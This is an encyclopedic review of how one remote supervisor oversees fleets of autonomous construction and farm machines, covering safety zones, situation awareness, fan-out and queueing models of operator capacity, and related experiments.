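# Human oversight of several interacting robots on construction sites and farms, and the qualification of remote operators

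## What it means to supervise several machines from a distance

In human oversight of several robots, one person or a small team watches a group of driverless machines, stops them when something goes wrong and sometimes drives one out of trouble. On construction sites and farms, the machines are bulldozers, dump trucks, rollers, tractors and sprayers. Many are ordinary models with added sensors, computers and radios. The person watching may stand beside the field or sit hundreds of kilometres away.

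Kajima (2023), a Japanese contractor, describes using automated machines to place one layer of the core of a rockfill dam. Staff in a control room sent instructions to trucks, bulldozers and vibrating rollers, which went through several cycles of filling. In each cycle, a truck hauls in material and tips it, a bulldozer spreads it to an even thickness, and a roller compacts it before the next load arrives. Nobody sits in the cabs. The control room staff do not steer the machines, but follow them on screens and step in when the cycle breaks down.

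A few people can run many machines this way. Two Kajima engineers, Izushi and Hamamoto (出石 and 浜本, 2024), report in *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®によるDXソリューション* that three controllers ran 14 machines at the Naruse Dam in northern Japan from a room in another part of the country. The practice is spreading to smaller jobs. *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, September 2026) describes one operator in charge of three rollers on a new runway in Puerto Rico. Japan's transport ministry (国土交通省) counted twice as many automated construction jobs in 2025 as before, and many of the new ones were not dams.

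### Driving, watching and taking over

"Remote control" covers at least three jobs, and they make quite different demands on a person.

The oldest form of supervision from a distance is remote operation, in which a person drives one machine through cameras and controls. Japanese contractors have long used it where a driver would be in danger. *Technology of Unmanned Construction System in Japan* (Chayama, Fujioka and colleagues, 2014) describes its use in disaster recovery, including on ground contaminated by radiation. The driver concentrates on one machine throughout, much as they would in the cab.

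Watching autonomous machines differs from operating machines remotely. *機械の無人運転における安全確保等に関する専門家検討会 中間とりまとめ* (2026), the interim report on unmanned machines by an expert panel of Japan's labour ministry (厚生労働省), defines autonomous operation as operation in which the machine controls its own normal running, and people only start it, watch it and stop it in an emergency. The distinction depends on who has control in normal running, not on how much of the movement is automatic. An excavator that levels its own bucket still counts as remotely operated, with driver assistance, if a distant driver keeps command and can step in at once. Because watching leaves the hands free, one person can watch several machines.

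*Attune* (2026), a study of the attention of remote robot operators, distinguishes continuous monitoring, in which the operator follows camera feeds for long stretches, from management by exception, in which the operator responds to alerts. Management by exception lets one person supervise more machines, but it also makes that person depend on the alerts, so a fault that raises no alarm may go unseen.

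A takeover occurs when a supervisor begins to operate a machine that had been running by itself, for example to back up a truck that has stopped in front of a rut. The supervisor is then driving and cannot watch the other machines, so the labour ministry's panel wants those either handed to a colleague or brought to a safe stop.

Sites combine these jobs. At Naruse, machines built the repetitive layers autonomously while someone in the same control room drove an excavator remotely to trim the slope at the edge. The trimming was not automated because, as Izushi and Hamamoto explain, it has no fixed pattern.

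### Machines that wait for one another

Earthmoving machines usually depend on one another, so supervising them is more complicated than watching the same number of machines on separate sites, where each can stop without affecting the rest. In a pilot in Singapore, the state developer JTC and Kajima are testing single retrofitted machines and plan to add bulldozers and dump trucks in 2027. AsiaOne's *Look, no operator* (2026) describes the planned sequence: excavators dig, a truck carries the soil away, a bulldozer spreads and levels it, and compactors follow. If the truck stops, the excavator has nowhere to put its next bucket of soil. A little later the bulldozer has no soil to spread, and then the compactors have to stop too.

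Machines that depend on one another lose more output to faults than machines that work separately. As a rough illustration, suppose four machines are each ready to work 95 per cent of the time and their faults are unrelated. Working separately, they deliver 95 per cent of what they could. If each needs the other three, work continues only while all four are ready, which is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent of the time. Real sites lose less than the remaining 19 per cent, because when a truck stops, the bulldozer can keep working on soil already tipped until it runs out.

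The machines also affect one another because they share space and a radio network. A truck that halts in the wrong place on a shared haul road blocks those behind it. Under the Japanese transport ministry's safety rules for automated construction (国土交通省, *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0*, 2024), a machine must stop by itself when it loses contact with the system that manages it. This is sensible for any one machine, but a fault in a shared network can then halt the whole fleet at once, wherever each machine is.

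The strongest link between the machines may be the need to protect whoever goes in to repair them. The Japan Federation of Construction Contractors told the labour ministry's panel that when a machine working alone breaks down, its members shut off the engine and go in. When several machines are running together, they stop every unmanned machine at once before anyone enters. A blocked sensor on one roller can therefore halt all the unmanned machines working with it.

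Supervising several machines is hard because their calls for attention arrive in bunches. When three machines stop, there may be three separate faults or only one, and the first machine to raise an alarm may not be the one with the problem. The supervisor has to trace the symptoms back to the cause while more calls come in.

Software does much of the coordination. Kajima's scheduler treats loading, hauling, spreading and rolling as jobs in a factory. Izushi and Hamamoto report that it can plan a 12-hour shift of about 30 machines and 1,500 tasks in roughly ten minutes, after which a control system compares every machine's progress with the plan and flags departures. This is a real help to the supervisor, since no person could keep 1,500 linked tasks in mind. The supervisor is left with the unforeseen events, which are likely to be the hard ones.

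### Situation awareness and mental workload

Researchers use two concepts to describe how well placed a supervisor is to deal with such an event. Situation awareness is knowing what the machines are doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. Mental workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention. A supervisor can lack situation awareness without being overloaded. Someone who has watched a quiet screen for two hours, for example, may be under no strain but have only a vague idea of where the trucks are.

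More machines tend to increase the demands on an operator's attention and the cognitive load. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, describes operators who switch between single drones and the whole mission, and who have to piece the scene together from separate camera feeds, maps and panels of readings. In *Mastering a robot workforce*, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2025) reviewed 44 studies of one person with several robots and also identified attention and cognitive load as the main difficulties.

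The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to stop the task and ask the operator about it. In a freeze probe, the experimenter pauses a simulation without warning, blanks the screen and asks what was on it. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, did this twelve times in 24 minutes with each of 31 volunteers, who were managing a simulated aircraft's fuel, radio, instruments and steering. At each pause they asked 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each of three levels of awareness. A perception question might ask whether a certain pump is on. A comprehension question might ask whether the fuel in a tank is rising or falling, which requires knowing about all the pumps that feed and drain it. A projection question might ask whether the tank will fall below its limit within 30 seconds. On a dam, the same three levels could be tested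 by asking whether truck 4 is loaded, whether the queue at the tipping point is growing, and whether the bulldozer will run out of material before the next truck arrives.

Freeze probes measure what people know rather than what they believe they know, but they require blanking the screens, and nobody can do that a dozen times a shift in a working control room.

Questionnaires are less disruptive. After a task, people fill in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), rating how demanding the situation was, how much attention they could supply and how well they understood it. The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The two questionnaires overlap. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous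 Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, cite an analysis of ratings from licensed control-room operators in which the demand and supply parts of SART correlated with the effort and mental demand scales of the NASA-TLX, but the understanding part did not. They also cite a comparison in which SART scores followed people's confidence more closely than their knowledge, so a confident supervisor with a wrong picture of the site could score well.

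Their own experiment used both forms. Eighteen people watched a simulated car or drone, and up to three other vehicles converged on it after about ten seconds. Threats could come from eight positions around the car and from 14 around the drone, spread over three altitudes. People watching the drone reported a heavier workload and poorer awareness because demand was higher and understanding weaker, not because they had less attention to give. A vest that vibrated on the side of the threat improved awareness without adding workload. This result is encouraging for control room design, but the participants were young university staff and students, each watched one vehicle at a time, and watching for ten seconds is very different from working a night shift.

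A measure of awareness would be most useful in a control room if it could be taken while the work goes on. Smith and colleagues tried to develop one using sensors that recorded volunteers' brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance and blood oxygen in the front of the brain. They built models to predict the freeze-probe scores from these signals and judged them by Q², which is 1 for perfect prediction of new data and 0 for doing no better than guessing the average. The models scored 0.36 for awareness overall, 0.26 for projection, 0.14 for perception and 0.00 for comprehension. Brain activity and eye movements helped most. The signals therefore carry some information about awareness, but they did not help predict whether a person understood what was going on, which a supervisor needs to do to find a single cause when three machines stop.

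### The closed zone

The basic safety measure on construction sites is to keep people and unmanned machines apart, because human attention is too fragile to rely on. The labour ministry's panel calls the machines' work area an access-controlled zone. The machines stay inside it, and people enter only when there is trouble. The zone is a fixed area, set for a working day or longer, and does not move with the machines.

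Under the transport ministry's rules, an unmanned area lies in the middle, surrounded by a buffer wide enough to contain a machine that behaves unexpectedly. A strong barrier or the terrain can replace the buffer if it would also contain the machine. Ordinary crews work outside these areas. Where a truck with a driver has to deliver material, the contractor can mark out a transfer strip on the boundary, and the ministry requires the driver to stay in the cab there.

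There are several ways to stop a machine inside the zone. *建設機械施工の自動化・遠隔化技術の普及による施工のオートメーション化に向けた取組*, by Matsuzawa and Nakane (松沢 and 中根), reports that contractors across four trial sites had installed measures including barricades, laser scanners, tags that let a machine detect the worker wearing one, and an automatic halt when communication fails. Sensors on the machines are a backup. Japan's construction equipment manufacturers told the labour ministry's panel that a machine cannot reliably prevent every contact by itself, so the contractor must keep people out.

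A line of tape is a much weaker zone than a concrete wall, and the panel does not treat the two alike. It estimates risk as a product of three factors:

risk = likelihood that someone enters × likelihood of an accident × severity of the injury

The first factor depends on the surroundings as well as the barrier. A fence that is good enough on a remote mountainside at night may be inadequate beside a school. A zone can replace the remaining safeguards only if it has proven highly reliable and someone other than the contractor has checked this.

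With all this in place, the supervisor is no longer the main safeguard against a bulldozer hitting somebody. The supervisor still starts the machines, watches for whatever the sensors miss, presses the emergency stop, decides when it is safe for a mechanic to go in, and makes sure that the ground around a stopped machine is clear before it moves again. Most of these duties come up rarely, and they tend to come up when something else has already failed.

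### Open fields

Construction sites are hard to automate. Moteki, Yamaguchi and Yuta (茂木, 山口 and 油田, 2023) point out in *建設機械施工における安全確保に関する一考察* that conditions differ between sites and change daily with the weather, so safety has depended on operators and workers far more than it does in a factory. Still, a contractor controls the site and can close part of it.

Farmers often cannot keep people away from the area where robots work. Fields border roads, footpaths and neighbours' land, and Japan's agricultural research organisation told the labour ministry's panel that fields vary so widely that safety measures have to assume people and robots will share the space. Safety then depends more on the machine's ability to detect a person and on whoever is watching. Robot tractors on sale in Japan since 2018 work unmanned within one field while the user watches from close by. Versions that let one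 person watch several machines remotely and that travel between fields without a driver are still in trials.

Farms have one advantage in that two tractors in two fields seldom wait for each other, although a combine and the cart that collects its grain do. Farms also have a strong reason to get people off the machines, because overturns and falls account for about 40 per cent of deaths in Japanese farm machinery accidents, according to the same organisation.

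Builders and farmers who want one person to oversee a fleet face the same three questions. How many machines can that person manage? The number matters less than how often the machines need help and whether they all need it at once. What qualifications does the person need for a job that is mostly watching but may require driving at any moment? How can the arrangement fail? A tired supervisor may miss an important event, or someone who has not driven a bulldozer for a year may suddenly have to drive one.

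## Models of how many machines one person can manage

Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to use a few measured times to calculate how many robots one person can manage. The simplest model divides the time a robot can work without help by the time the help takes. Later models add delays that this ratio leaves out. The models can be compared on a hypothetical site where each driverless roller runs for an average of 20 minutes before it needs help, and each intervention takes the supervisor an average of 2 minutes.

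### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage at an acceptable level of performance. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from how a robot's performance falls when nobody attends to it. Their example is a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its average progress over many trips declines with the time since the user last dealt with it. The neglect time (NT) is how long the robot's performance takes to fall below an acceptable level. The interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to restore it to that level.

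A robot therefore goes through cycles of length NT + IT, and the person is occupied for IT of each one. Olsen and Goodrich call this share the robot attention demand:

attention demand = IT / (NT + IT)

Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into all of one person's time:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Each roller takes 2 minutes in every 22, or about 9 per cent of the supervisor's time, so the formula allows 20/2 + 1 = 11 rollers. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that the person has time to help ten other robots while one runs by itself, and the "plus one" counts that original robot.

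One supervisor could manage that many rollers only if each needed help just as the supervisor finished with the one before. Eleven interventions of 2 minutes fill the whole 22-minute cycle, so the supervisor's utilisation, the share of time spent attending to machines, is 100 per cent. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010), in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, add that the formula assumes a person who returns to each robot at exactly the right moment and never lingers or gets distracted. They expect that real operators will rarely do this.

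The "plus one" also assumes that a machine keeps working while it gets help. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, count activity time, meaning all the time a robot makes progress after a command, including any overlap with the intervention. If O is the share of the intervention during which the robot is also working, their version becomes:

fan-out = NT / IT + O

O is 1 for a car, which makes progress the whole time someone is steering it, and 0 for a factory robot, which does nothing useful while a technician sets it up. A construction machine that someone is backing out of a rut is closer to the factory robot. With O at 0, the supervisor can keep at most ten rollers working.

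Neglect time is hard to measure because it depends on more than the machine. It is shorter on rougher ground and when the operator distrusts the robot. Olsen and Wood first measured it by placing a robot at a random location, giving it a goal and timing how long it made progress. The results were too long, because real users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or set short goals they believed the robot could reach.

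Neglect time can also rise just because the robot is slower, which brings no benefit. If the rollers ran at half speed and went 40 minutes between calls, the formula would give a limit of 21, but together they would roll slightly less ground than the original 11.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula in races. Eight people at a time each directed 18 simulated robots through a maze to find ten targets. The researchers could not time the interactions directly, since most of the work goes on in the user's head, so they calculated interaction time from activity time and the average number of active robots. If the formula held, interaction time should stay the same when the robots became more capable but the controls did not change. It stayed near 3, while the number of robots people kept active rose from 1.5 when the robots stopped at every obstacle to 5.1 when they planned a way round.

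The formula fit a later race less well. The researchers varied the robots' speed, and with the slowest robots people kept 4.4 active instead of 1.6. The calculated interaction time rose by about 40 per cent, from 2.5 to 3.5, which Olsen and Wood attributed to the extra effort of checking more robots and switching between them. Each intervention therefore takes longer as the fleet grows, which the formula does not account for. On the invented site, the same rise would lengthen the interaction time from 2 minutes to 2.8 and reduce fan-out from 11 to 8.

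### Switching costs and mixed fleets

Crandall and colleagues examined what happens when a person returns to a neglected robot. At first the robot's performance does not improve, and it may keep falling, because the person is still working out where the robot is and what went wrong. This delay lengthens the interaction and means the person has to return earlier to keep the robot's performance acceptable. If the supervisor needs one minute to understand a roller's problem before the 2 minutes of help, fan-out falls from 11 to 20/3 + 1, or 7.7.

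The basic formula assumes identical robots, but an earthmoving site has trucks, bulldozers and rollers. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. Suppose five of the rollers work with a truck that can run alone for only 8 minutes and takes 3 minutes to help. Helping all five rollers takes 10 minutes, so the team fails the check, but it would pass with four rollers, which take 8 minutes.

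This test is cautious. Because the truck needs help about twice as often as a roller, a supervisor could keep up with all six machines by helping three rollers in one gap and two in the next. But the test identifies the machine that sets the limit. An average would not show this, because the six machines together take up only about 73 per cent of the supervisor's time.

Crandall and colleagues used measurements from people handling one or two robots to predict how fast other people would complete a search with three. The predictions were close in simple mazes and ranked the mixes of robots almost correctly in all the mazes. But in the hardest mazes, people with the less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted. The researchers had modeled the robots as independent, but any robot could collect any target, so people parked them in different areas and waited for a target to appear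 near one.

### Time lost before help arrives

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that the formula leaves out the time a vehicle spends waiting for a person. It may wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. They add both delays to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + waiting time) + 1

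They measured the delays with 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, who each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. The drones flew themselves, and the operators replanned routes and approved weapons. Queueing for a busy operator took 35 seconds on average, while problems that nobody had noticed caused delays of 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones.

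Including the delays cut the predicted fan-out in the harder sessions by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The most automated display, which armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, had the smallest cut. A display that warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes did worst, because its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the result suggests that giving a supervisor more to optimise can distract them from the machines.

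If cuts of that size applied to the rollers, one person could manage 7 at best and fewer than 4 at worst, instead of 11. Better alerts might recover some of the loss. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) tested a robot that had learned when to call its operator. The robot sent fewer alerts than one with a fixed threshold, while workload fell and performance improved. Participants valued the alerts most when they were busy with another task, which is when a supervisor is most likely to miss a stopped machine.

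### The same site as a queue

The waiting time in Cummings and Mitchell's formula must be measured, but queueing theory can calculate the part caused by a busy supervisor. The rollers fit a standard model in which the supervisor is the only server and the rollers are a fixed number of customers that leave after service and return later. The fixed number matters because a roller that has already stopped cannot add another request to the queue.

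The model assumes that running times and intervention times are exponentially distributed, with averages still at 20 and 2 minutes. A roller that has run for 15 minutes is therefore no more likely to stop in the next minute than one that has just restarted, and most interventions are short but a few are long.

Take six rollers, and let p(k) be the share of time during which k of them are stopped, either waiting or getting help. The other 6 − k are running, and each stops once every 20 minutes on average. The supervisor restarts one every 2 minutes. Over a long shift, the number of stopped rollers must go up from k to k + 1 as often as it comes back down:

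p(k) × (6 − k)/20 = p(k + 1) × 1/2

This gives p(k + 1) = p(k) × (6 − k)/10. If p(0) is the share of time when nothing is stopped, the shares for one to six stopped rollers are 0.6, 0.3, 0.12, 0.036, 0.0072 and 0.0007 times p(0). All seven shares add up to 2.064 × p(0), which must equal 1, so p(0) is 0.485. The supervisor has nothing to fix 48 per cent of the time and is busy for the other 52 per cent.

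The waiting time follows in three steps:

1. A supervisor who is busy 51.5 per cent of the time, at 2 minutes per job, completes 0.258 interventions a minute.
2. Each intervention gives 20 minutes of running, so on average 0.258 × 20 = 5.15 rollers are running, or 86 per cent of the six. The other 0.85 are stopped.
3. Dividing the average number stopped by the number of stops per minute gives the length of a stop: 0.85/0.258 = 3.3 minutes. Help takes 2 of these, so the roller waits for about 1.3.

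With 11 rollers, the same steps show that the supervisor is busy 84 per cent of the time, the wait is 4.3 minutes, and only 76 per cent of the rollers are running on average. Adding five rollers has raised the average number at work by only 3.2, from 5.2 to 8.4. That average can never exceed ten, however many rollers the contractor buys, because one person can complete at most one intervention every 2 minutes and each gives 20 minutes of work.

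The average wait does not show how often waits are long. In the same model, the share of calls that wait more than five minutes rises from about 8 per cent with six rollers to about 35 per cent with 11.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. The supervisor is busy 66 per cent of the time with eight rollers and 73 per cent with nine, so that limit allows eight. Putting the queue's waiting times into Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives a lower answer. With six rollers, each waits 1.3 minutes, and the formula gives a maximum of 7.1 rollers. With seven, each waits 1.7 minutes and the maximum falls to 6.4, so the formula allows only six. Both answers are well below 11, and neither includes any time for problems that go unnoticed.

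Whetten and colleagues give another reason to leave operators some slack. They simulated teams of operators and found evidence that people may be more effective below their maximum capacity than at it. A contractor who wants the most work done may therefore not want the highest possible fan-out.

### When one takeover stops the others

So far, when a roller has stopped, only its own work has been lost. If the rule proposed by the labour ministry's panel takes effect, more work will be lost during a takeover, because a supervisor who takes control of one machine will have to stop the others unless a colleague can watch them.

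Suppose every takeover halts the whole fleet for its 2 minutes. With six rollers running, the next call comes after 20/6 = 3.3 minutes on average. Then everything stops for 2 minutes, restarts and runs for another 3.3. The running share is therefore:

3.3 / (3.3 + 2) = 62.5 per cent

With 11 rollers, a call comes every 1.8 minutes, and the share of time the fleet is running falls to 48 per cent. No roller has to queue, because the others cannot break down while the fleet is standing still.

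| Rollers | Supervisor busy, rollers independent | Average wait, rollers independent | Rollers running, independent | Rollers running, all stop for each takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 1.3 min | 5.2 (86%) | 3.8 (62.5%) |
| 8 | 66% | 2.2 min | 6.6 (83%) | 4.4 (56%) |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 min | 8.4 (76%) | 5.2 (48%) |

If all the rollers stop for each takeover, 11 rollers do about as much work as six that do not stop, and going from six to 11 adds the work of only one and a half rollers.

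Utilisation is a poor guide here to how many machines one person can manage. When the whole fleet stops for each takeover, the supervisor of six rollers is busy only 37.5 per cent of the time and the supervisor of 11 only 52 per cent, both less than if the rollers were independent. The figures are low because all the machines stand still during takeovers, so a manager who looked at utilisation alone might wrongly conclude that the supervisor had room for more.

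Most sites probably fall between the two cases. For example, a takeover in one closed zone does not have to stop machines in another. If a second person watches the rest of the fleet during a takeover, the figures for independent machines apply again, but the site has to pay another salary. Interdependence can even help, as it did in the mazes of Crandall and colleagues. If one roller stops, another may be able to cover its strip.

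The available space also limits how many machines can work at once, whoever supervises them. When Olsen and Wood started all their robots in one corner of a maze, the robots were too crowded for people to get many of them moving. The researchers then spread the robots around the edge, which a contractor with a single haul road cannot do with its machines.

### Faults that come together

The queueing model assumes that each roller stops independently of the others. The term (6 − k)/20 reflects this by giving every running roller the same constant rate of stopping. But rain, dust and a weak radio signal affect all the rollers at once.

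If rain halves the neglect time of six rollers from 20 to 10 minutes, the supervisor is busy 81 per cent of the time instead of 52, and the average wait rises from 1.3 to 2.8 minutes. A quiet, dry afternoon does not make up for this, because the supervisor cannot use its spare time to handle the wet morning's calls. A monthly average can therefore look acceptable even though the supervisor could not keep up with the fleet for several hours.

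A shared fault causes even longer waits. If a radio failure stops all six rollers at once and the supervisor has to restart them one by one, at 2 minutes each, the first gets help immediately and the last waits 10 minutes, for an average of 5. With 11 rollers, the average wait is 10 minutes and the longest is 20. If the six-roller failure happened every two hours and nothing else went wrong, the supervisor would be busy for 12 minutes in 120, a utilisation of only 10 per cent, yet the average wait would be almost four times as long as it was at 52 per cent with independent faults.

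Shared causes sometimes reduce the supervisor's work. If restoring the radio link restarts every machine, six stops need only one repair. But the supervisor must first recognise the six alarms as one fault, and the models don't account for the time or effort this takes.

### An estimate for ten robots

In *Reverse to Advance* (July 2026), Qiao, Yuan and colleagues trained robot arms on tasks such as fitting a disk over a rod. After each attempt, the arm tried to undo its work and start again, and a person reset the scene when that failed. These resets took a total of 21 to 45 seconds over runs of 17 to 41 minutes, so the person's average workload looks low.

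From these single-robot runs they calculated the load on one operator shared by ten robots:

utilisation = 10 × intervention time / autonomous running time

The results were 8.5 per cent for the disk task, 22.3 per cent for a brush, 23.6 per cent for a computer mouse and 30.8 per cent for a test tube. With the same measurements, the fan-out formula would allow even more robots, with 33 on the test-tube task and 118 on the disk task.

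Qiao and colleagues say that they did not run ten robots together and that the averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". They suggest staggering the robots' work and pausing only the robot that needs help, but have not measured whether this would reduce peaks in alerts. Their figures include time spent on repairs but not time spent watching for trouble. A laboratory arm that fails to reset also doesn't hold up other machines, whereas a stopped truck on a haul road usually does.

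A working arrangement from the same month, described in *HELP* (2026), needed more people. Two people supervised 12 robots at once, or six robots per person. One stayed on the floor, continuously watching the robots, resetting them and choosing which needed a takeover. The other did the remote driving. During a takeover, the person on the floor could still watch the other 11 robots.

### What the models leave out

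In all these models, the supervisor works at a constant speed, so helping a machine takes 2 minutes in both the first hour of a shift and the tenth. The long spells of camera-watching described in *Attune* probably affect that speed. If a tired supervisor of six rollers takes 3 minutes per intervention instead of 2, the average wait rises from 1.3 to 3.1 minutes.

The models also account poorly for the time a supervisor needs, after driving one machine for several minutes, to find out what the others have been doing. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining this awareness was probably the largest limit on fan-out, regardless of what the robots could do. They suspected that software that picks the next robot for the user might slow this down, because the user would not know why it had picked that robot. Cummings and Mitchell tried to separate this time from the rest of the interaction time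 but could not, because their software recorded which drone a person was working on but not when the person understood its situation. The minute added to the interaction time in the switching example above is only a guess at the size of the effect.

The most serious gap in the queueing model is its treatment of rare dangerous events. It counts a minute of delay the same whether a roller is standing idle or a bulldozer is moving towards somebody who has walked into the zone. A later model by Breslow and colleagues, described in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024), partly addresses this by including the time a person has to solve a problem before it causes damage. A designer can then tell which delays matter, provided somebody has thought of the event and can estimate that time.

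An emergency that takes five minutes and happens once in 1,000 hours adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to utilisation, so it does not visibly change any of the fleet sizes calculated here. But a supervisor with a larger fleet is more likely to be busy with another machine when the emergency begins. If the rollers are independent and the emergency happens at a random moment, the chance of this is 52 per cent with six rollers and 84 per cent with 11.

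## Experiments and field exercises with one supervisor and many robots

Experiments are needed to test whether people can cope with the number of robots that a formula gives for a site. Researchers usually give one person more and more robots and record when performance starts to decline. For their 2025 review, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski selected 44 studies from 658 records. They compared the mix of robots, the roles of people and robots, interface design and the effects on performance, and drew up a checklist for designing or evaluating such systems.

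An earlier paper by Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024) covers 35 studies from the same 658 records. About 63 per cent used only ground robots, 17 per cent only drones and 11 per cent both. Most dealt with search and rescue, usually with the operator looking for victims. In two papers, one person directed a mobile camera, a ground robot and a crane in a simulated assembly job, a task close to construction. The fields named in the studies do not include earthmoving or farm work.

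The teams were small. In 20 of the 35 studies, nobody supervised more than five robots, and the largest team had 20 robots. About half the studies examined how the number of robots per operator affected performance, but few looked for the fan-out, the point at which adding another robot stops helping. Two studies put it at nine robots, while a third study found that performance seemed to level off at six.

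Twenty-two of the studies measured workload, 18 of them with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, but only nine measured situation awareness. None of the operator measures that Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski list covers fatigue, a serious omission for anyone planning a 12-hour shift.

### Watching without driving

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle range from two to 12. Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University suspected that the estimates differ largely because most experiments mix watching with driving. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), they tested watching by itself, with 24 participants and three to nine simulated driverless cars.

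*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes the set-up in more detail. Each participant watched three, five, seven and nine cars in separate 15-minute trials. A single 50-inch screen showed videos of the cars driving around a simulation of Coventry. Every so often a car stopped, for about 20 seconds on average, and the participant had to judge whether it was stuck or just waiting, for example at a traffic light. Participants who thought a car was stuck handed it to an imaginary second operator and went back to watching.

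Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and people monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage, handing over cars that would soon have moved off by themselves. According to the paper, people could handle temporary surges to nine cars without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University announced that performance with nine "dropped considerably". The two accounts may rest on different measures, and with 24 participants, a real drop could also fall short of statistical significance.

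The fan-out formula would have allowed far more cars. Each car made a stop designed to prompt a handover about once every ten minutes, and the university reports an average response time of 13 seconds. Dividing 600 seconds by 13 and adding one gives 47 cars. Even with nine cars, these responses would have filled only about a fifth of the participant's time, so much of the effort must have gone into work the formula leaves out, such as checking ordinary stops and looking from one video to the next.

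Bogg and Birrell also used the experiment to test what happens when an alert is missing. The border of each video was green while the car was moving. It turned amber after the car had stood still for ten seconds, which meant that the stop was probably temporary, and red if the car's software could not tell whether it would move again. In each trial, they made one car's last stop much longer than ten seconds but left the border unchanged.

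People intervened more often, whether or not the car needed help. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more of the cars that needed it. They think the amber border had been reassuring people that the system had registered the stop. But the altered stop always came at the end of a car's run, so tiredness or impatience may explain part of the difference.

If that explanation is right, the alert saves the supervisor work by preventing needless handovers, but it also prevents some that are needed. People also relied heavily on the cars' text messages, which is efficient as long as the software detects its own failures. They intervened 92 per cent of the time when the message was a request for help and left the car alone 94 per cent of the time when it was not.

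Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a confirmation when all is well and no message when it is unsure. This would be risky on a construction site, where a machine with a broken radio sends no message either. More specific information might work better. Over half of the needless interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, and participants said they could not tell how this was going. A supervisor watching a stationary dump truck would have the same problem without a sign that it was still being loaded.

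Highways News' *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* describes the participants as experienced drivers with limited monitoring experience. They were not control room staff. Their task was also easier than a site supervisor's in one respect, because they never had to take over a car and then work out what the other cars had been doing.

### When the number of robots changes

The Coventry participants watched a fixed number of cars in each trial, but a working fleet grows and shrinks as machines break down or return from refuelling. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested the effect of such changes with 34 people online. The participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying in a flock. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then reported which of four colours it had been and rated their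 workload from 1 to 7.

In the first study, 16 people watched clips of flocks of 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones either stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. When the flock had just grown, they rated their workload the same as or lower than when it had already been that size. When it had just shrunk, they rated their workload the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort had lingered. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the flock had grown or shrunk.

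In the second study, 18 people saw flocks of 8 to 24 robots, with larger jumps in number. When the number changed by eight, workload ratings no longer depended on whether it rose or fell, but accuracy was worse after increases and better after decreases. A manager who relied on workload ratings would have missed this difference, although several participants said afterwards that big jumps had made them feel stressed or panicked.

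Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots a few at a time, which would be easy at the start of a shift. They also suggest using a large change to "shock" the operator out of any lingering workload, but this seems sensible only when the fleet is shrinking, because large increases made people less accurate. The effects were modest, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring. Real operators would spend more of their time giving robots tasks and dealing with new problems.

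### Knowing when to leave a robot alone

Inexperienced supervisors may step in too soon, like the people who micromanaged three cars. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with moderate experience and five experienced operators. Each watched one simulated tracked robot explore four tunnel systems and could intervene once per system by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to.

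Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, so the researchers could compare the timing of each intervention with the moment the robot had been stuck for ten seconds. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from each intervention to see how much of the tunnels the robot explored.

Novices stepped in earliest. The other two groups waited until closer to failure, which gave the robot time to free itself. The experienced operators tended to point the robot away from trouble, while others often sent it on detours. Robots helped by the other two groups explored significantly more than unaided robots, but robots helped by novices did not.

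In one tunnel system, the robot did better alone than with human help. It kept moving for most of the mission, but near the end it mistakenly chose a long tunnel that it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. The equivalent on a dam would be a roller that keeps compacting a finished strip, which a supervisor who looks for stationary machines would miss.

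Confidence was a poor indicator of skill. On a scale of 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average, the middle group at 4.2, and experienced operators at 6.8. An employer who chose supervisors by their confidence might therefore pick the wrong people.

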